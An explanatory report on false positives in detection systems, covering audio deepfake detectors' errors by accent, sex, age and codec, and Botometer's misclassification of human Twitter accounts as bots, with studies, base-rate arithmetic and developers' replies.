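*Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that cleaning noisy and compressed audio with a commercial tool, Adobe Podcast Enhance, improved detection. This seems to contradict the result on noise reduction, but the researchers had damaged the audio first, and better overall detection does not mean that fewer genuine clips were flagged.

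*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) reports that evening out the loudness of human speech also made detectors more likely to flag it. The processing raises the background noise and flattens the peaks of the voice, which resembles the damage done by some codecs.

*RTCFake* (Xue, Yi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset that could help separate these effects from those of accent and age. It contains about 600 hours of speech in total, including both the original recordings and copies sent through Zoom and similar platforms. If a detector accepts a genuine recording but flags its transmitted copy, the speaker's accent cannot be the only cause.

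### Narrowing the gaps

Raising the threshold is the simplest remedy. In the accent table, the higher threshold cuts the false positive rate from 29.3 to 2.3 percent for American women and from 73.8 to 27.5 percent for South Asian women. The detector then misses 8 percent of ASVspoof's synthetic clips instead of 0.23 percent, and it probably misses more from newer generators. The gap between South Asian and Canadian women shrinks from 52 to 27 percentage points, but South Asian women become 30 times as likely as Canadian women to be flagged, up from 3.4 times.

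An operator can also leave doubtful clips unclassified. In an NPR test carried by Michigan Public (2024), a tool called AI Voice Detector misjudged 20 of 84 clips when any score of 60 percent or more counted as AI-generated. The company later raised the threshold to 80 percent and labeled scores between 20 and 80 "inconclusive". This spares some real speakers an accusation, but it also leaves more synthetic clips unflagged.

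Researchers have tried using separate thresholds for men and women. In *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) report that in their earlier work this cut the gap between them in false positive rates by 54 to 75 percent without lowering accuracy. But overall accuracy can hide a cost to one group. If an operator raises the threshold for men so that fewer real men are flagged, more synthetic male voices will pass.

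The new study varied the ratio of men to women in the training data across 384 models. The sex with fewer examples had higher error rates for 31 of 32 kinds of synthetic speech, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether detectors favor men or women. Balanced data nearly closed the gap for detectors that used spectrograms, but not for those that started from WavLM, a large pretrained speech network. With unbalanced data, separate thresholds for men and women worsened one combined measure of fairness.

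The paper also stresses that no adjustment of thresholds changed the 1.3-point gap in EER. No adjustment could have, because each group's EER is calculated at its own threshold, whatever threshold the operator uses. Separate thresholds may still help reduce false positives.

Phukan and colleagues trained new detectors on older people's speech in English and Chinese. The equal error rate (EER) for older English speakers fell to 11 percent with a similar detector and to 1.5 percent with their best system. But the new training data came from the same two speech collections as the test data and shared a codec with it, so the older voices alone may not explain the gain.

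Vendors say their products have overcome some of these problems. Resemble AI cites a peer-reviewed study as evidence that its detector performs the same regardless of a caller's gender, age or accent. The study covered only native speakers of American English, so it does not show how the detector performs on South Asian or Australian accents. The accent rates in the table come from a 2024 test of a research model and may not apply to any current product.

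### What a flag does to a caller

*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) found that conversation is consistently harder for detectors than read or broadcast speech, and argues that a detector alone is not enough protection for tasks such as account recovery. Wrongly flagging customers' voices could lock them out of their own accounts. Calling again might not help, since they would have the same voice and be calling from the same phone. A code sent to a customer's usual phone would not help if they called because they had lost it.

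Suppose 10 of 10,000 callers use synthetic voices and the detector catches 9. It would also flag about 230 genuine callers at the stricter threshold's rate for American women, or about 2,750 at its rate for South Asian women. A bank's rates could be much lower, but it would have to measure them on its own customers and phone lines to know.

In court, a wrong flag could discredit a genuine recording, and an expert's match with another recording of the same person would not prove it genuine. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two practicing forensic voice examiners and found that synthetic speech can pass as the imitated person's voice even when an examiner explicitly considers synthesis. They recommend that examiners use a detector's score only if someone has validated and calibrated the detector for conditions like those of the case, and otherwise call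 the recording's origin inconclusive.

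## Human accounts flagged as bots

A bot detector can use everything an account has done in public, whereas a voice detector has only a recording. The best-known bot detector is Botometer, a free tool that Indiana University launched in 2014 as BotOrNot. It scored Twitter (now X) accounts on how automated they seemed. Journalists and ordinary users looked up single accounts, while researchers ran long lists of them to estimate how many bots were taking part in discussions of elections or vaccines.

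### How Botometer scored an account

Botometer downloaded an account's recent activity and converted it into more than 1,000 numbers, or *features*. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) sorts these features into six groups: profile (such as the number of followers), friends, network, tweet timing, tweet content and tweet sentiment.

A random forest, a set of many decision trees, then turned the features into a score. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions learned from accounts labeled human or bot. If 62 of 100 trees classify an account as a bot, its raw score is 0.62. Botometer adjusted the raw score and reported it on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0 to 5 on its website. It offered one score for accounts that tweet in English and a "universal" score that ignored language.

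The method works only if human accounts have a lot in common. In *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020), Botometer's developers reported that people behaved more consistently across their datasets than bots. But those datasets can't include every way people use Twitter.

Botometer scored accounts but did not classify them, so anyone who wanted to count bots had to choose a threshold. Many researchers used 0.5. Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) used 0.43, which had been the most accurate threshold on 206 hand-coded accounts. Keller and Klinger used 0.76 in a study of German political parties' followers. *Spotting political social bots in Twitter* (2020), a study of Spain's 2019 election, counted the accounts with the top 5 percent of scores as bots, a method that labels about 5 percent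 of any collection of accounts as bots.

### Politicians and self-declared bots

*The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested Botometer's third version on five lists of accounts:

- 516 members of the German parliament,
- 502 members of the US Congress,
- 928 bots, most of them English-language accounts from Botwiki, a directory of creative bots,
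- 27 German-language bots, and
- 1,462 people and 699 bots that Botometer's makers had labeled themselves and partly used for training.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser used a script to request a score for every account each day from March 3 to June 2, 2019. They then assumed that 15 percent of Twitter accounts are bots and calculated what a researcher would find at two thresholds from earlier studies. These were 0.76 on the universal score and 0.25 on the "complete automation probability", a more cautious score that allows for bots being a minority.

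| Threshold | Accounts | Bots caught | Flagged accounts that were human | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal score, 0.76 | All lists | 20% | 41% | 2.5% |
| Universal score, 0.76 | German politicians and Botwiki-type bots | 10% | 76% | 5.6% |
| Automation probability, 0.25 | All lists | 29% | 45% | 4.2% |
| Automation probability, 0.25 | German politicians and Botwiki-type bots | 18% | 70% | 7.4% |

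The last column is calculated from the two before it. In the first row, 100,000 accounts would include 15,000 bots, and Botometer would catch 3,000 of them. If those make up 59 percent of the accounts it flags, it would also flag about 2,100 of the 85,000 human accounts, or 2.5 percent.

A flag in the first row has a likelihood ratio of about 8, which is useful evidence that the account is a bot. The ratio in the second row is only 1.8. If only 5 percent of accounts were bots instead of the assumed 15, about 70 percent of the accounts flagged in the first row would be human.

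Botometer scored a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen American politician 93 percent of the time, but higher than a randomly chosen German politician only 77 percent of the time. Both tests used the same bots, so the difference must come from the politicians' accounts.

Language may explain the difference, but the evidence is mixed. The English score should have suited German accounts worse, but it separated the German politicians from these bots slightly better than the universal score did (82 percent). It did worse only with the 27 German bots, which are too few to settle the matter. Botometer may also have learned to recognize the Americans. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that it flagged 47 percent of Congress members at a threshold of 0.5 in April 2018 and only 0.4 percent in May 2019. Gallwitz and Kreil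 suspect that its makers had added those accounts to the training data in the meantime.

Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27 percent of the 928 bots scored at least once above 0.76 and at least once below it, as did 7.4 percent of the German politicians and 0.6 percent of the Americans. A researcher who collected scores on a single day could therefore have flagged different politicians by collecting them a week later.

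### Checking flagged accounts by hand

Politicians are unusual users, so their results don't show how often Botometer flagged ordinary people. Gallwitz and Kreil instead examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in large studies. They read the tweets, looked at timing patterns and the software that had sent each tweet, and tried to identify the owners.

Keller and Klinger reported that 9.9 percent of German parties' followers were bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same threshold, Botometer flagged 270,572 of 521,991 followers, or 52 percent. They checked 109 of the flagged accounts, spaced evenly through the list, and found no bots.

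They concluded that the best guess for the number of bots among the followers was zero. That goes a little too far, because finding no bots in a sample of 109 is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to about 7,300 bots among the flagged accounts. Even with that many bots, Botometer would have flagged at least half of the human followers, roughly nine times the rate at which it flagged German politicians at the same threshold.

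The second study, by Dunn and colleagues, scored 5.1 million accounts that tweeted about vaccines and classified 197,971 as bots at a threshold of 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of the flagged accounts. Eleven no longer existed, 116 belonged to people or organizations and showed no automation, and five were at least partly automated but were unrelated to campaigns against vaccines. Even if all 11 missing accounts had been bots, 88 percent of the sample would have been human.

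The false positive rate here was only about 3.5 percent, but most flags were still wrong because there were so few bots. Detectors of AI-written essays have the same base-rate problem. Two other teams got similar results. One found no bots among 500 users in the debate about masks, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them. The other found one automated account among 68 that Botometer had flagged.

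Bot counts from Botometer are hard to correct for the detector's errors because its false positive rate ranged from a few percent to more than half, depending on whose accounts it scored. Comparing it with a second detector doesn't necessarily help. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022) compared Botometer with Bot Sentinel and took their similar totals, 25.3 and 26.5 percent, as a sign that Botometer's count was accurate. But the tools agreed on only 61.9 percent of accounts, and two tools that flagged those shares at random would agree on 61.6 percent. Some disagreement is natural because Bot Sentinel also looks for trolls, but the similar totals are weak evidence that either count is right.

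### Silence, heavy posting and other honest habits

Botometer's most common mistake was to flag quiet accounts. More than 20 percent of the 109 party followers had tweeted exactly once. One of these users had asked Microsoft for help with an account in 2017. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account got close to the maximum score after its first tweet. Long inactivity also raised scores. In *Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (2019), a study of Arabic accounts, Botometer gave 12 of 17 accounts with at most 100 tweets a score above the midpoint of its scale, although human judges had placed them below it.

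Some very active people were also flagged as bots. The team that studied the mask debate described many of its 29 false positives as hyperactive users who wrote their own posts and talked with others.

Organizations and their staff were another large group of flagged accounts. In 2019 tests, Botometer flagged 35.9 percent of staff at the German news agency dpa, 21.9 percent at UN Women and 17.7 percent of Reuters journalists. The vaccine sample included a medical-law association and a Wisconsin farming newspaper. Gallwitz and Kreil could only guess at the causes. One local party branch often shared its Facebook and Instagram posts on Twitter, which may have looked automated, and six party followers had posted at least one tweet through a mobile game.

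A lack of training data in a user's language can also cause errors. Bot Sentinel (2020) acknowledged that its tool, trained on English tweets, wrongly flagged non-English accounts more often. The Arabic study lists other factors that may have raised people's Botometer scores, such as using many hashtags or having followers who looked fake, which an account's owner can't fully control.

### The developers' reply

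Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues accepted that Botometer makes mistakes but argued that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser might have overestimated its false positive rate. Politicians often have media teams that schedule tweets, so some of their accounts may be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser answered by checking the accounts of all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76. Only one showed anything like automation, a link that copied Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

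The developers' own evidence suggests that the two sides disagreed about inactive accounts. The developers examined 50 accounts labeled human that their new version rated as likely bots, and decided that most of the labels were out of date. Their reasons included spam, control by outside apps, and years of inactivity. A person's account does not become a bot when they stop tweeting, so some of these accounts may have been ordinary false positives.

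The new version, released in 2020, combined the old classifier with others specialized in particular kinds of bot, such as fake followers. On six test collections, the average share of bots it caught rose from 42 to 84 percent, while the share of flagged accounts that really were bots rose from 52 to 64 percent. The developers also added most of Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's accounts to the training data. This probably helped the tool classify politicians, but those accounts can no longer serve as independent control data.

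Botometer's developers also argued that researchers had misused the score. The tool's website warned that calling everything above an arbitrary threshold a bot was "probably not the best way to think about it". *Out of the Shadows* (2021), a study of the hacker collective Anonymous, adopted this view and treated the score as a measure of how much an account behaved like a bot.

The warning about thresholds was sound, but Emilio Ferrara, one of Botometer's creators, had himself used a threshold of 0.5 to estimate how many bots took part in the 2016 American election. Comparing scores without a threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that the shape of the score distribution differed between lists of people, so a group with higher scores doesn't necessarily contain more bots.

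*Botometer 101* (2022), the developers' guide for social scientists, accuses some critics of cherry-picking errors and attacking a straw man, though it also says Botometer has trouble with inactive and non-English accounts. The cherry-picking charge applies better to lists of Nobel laureates and news agencies than to Gallwitz and Kreil's systematic samples. By 2023 the two sides' advice had largely converged. The developers' chapter *Social Bots* (2023) recommends hand-labeling a batch of accounts from the setting under study and training a classifier on them. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who still considered Botometer useful, wanted researchers to check flagged accounts by hand.

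Developers can also decline to judge accounts with too little activity. Carnegie Mellon University advises users of BotHunter, a different detector, to collect at least 20 days of tweets or 40 tweets. Following that advice would have excluded the people who tweeted once.

### After Twitter restricted its data

Botometer depended on data from Twitter, which tightened access in 2023. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) uses Botometer's logs to show that public use fell from about 520 checks a day in June to zero by early July. The tool returned in 2024 as Botometer X, which relies on scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to the *Botometer X Python API* documentation from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe). Users can still get a new score by supplying the data, according to the university's *Botometer Pro Api*.

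Elmas's logs offer some support for the scores. The study sampled 5,000 accounts that people had looked up between 2020 and 2023 and checked in August 2026 whether the platform had suspended them. The estimated share suspended ranged from 6.5 to 23.3 percent across score levels and was generally higher at higher scores. But suspension doesn't prove automation, and most high-scoring accounts had not been suspended.

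The most recent manual check is in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how Twitter users respond to fake news. From their sample of very active users, the researchers examined all 272 accounts with bot scores above 0.4 and suspected only 11 of being bots. About 96 percent of the flags were therefore probably wrong, though this is not the false positive rate, which is the share of human accounts that get flagged.

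Researchers still use Botometer to count bots. A 2026 study of cancer misinformation tried every threshold from 2.5 to 4 on the five-point scale because of the risk of false positives. Varying the threshold shows whether a conclusion depends on it, but not whether the flagged accounts are bots. In Gallwitz and Kreil's party sample, every account scored above 3.8, but none was a bot.

Language models have made convincing automated accounts cheap to run. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reported that X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July 2026. Lowering a bot detector's threshold to catch such accounts may flag more real people, just as lowering the threshold for detecting fake photographs flagged more real ones.

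In October 2026, X began asking flagged accounts to pass a test showing that a real person runs them, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) and MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026). The test gives wrongly flagged people a way to respond, which researchers' lists of "bots" did not. It can't show who writes the posts, since a person could pass and then let a chatbot reply to everyone. But the number of flagged users who pass would be a minimum count of the real people X's detector had wrongly suspected, and outside researchers could use that figure if X published it.
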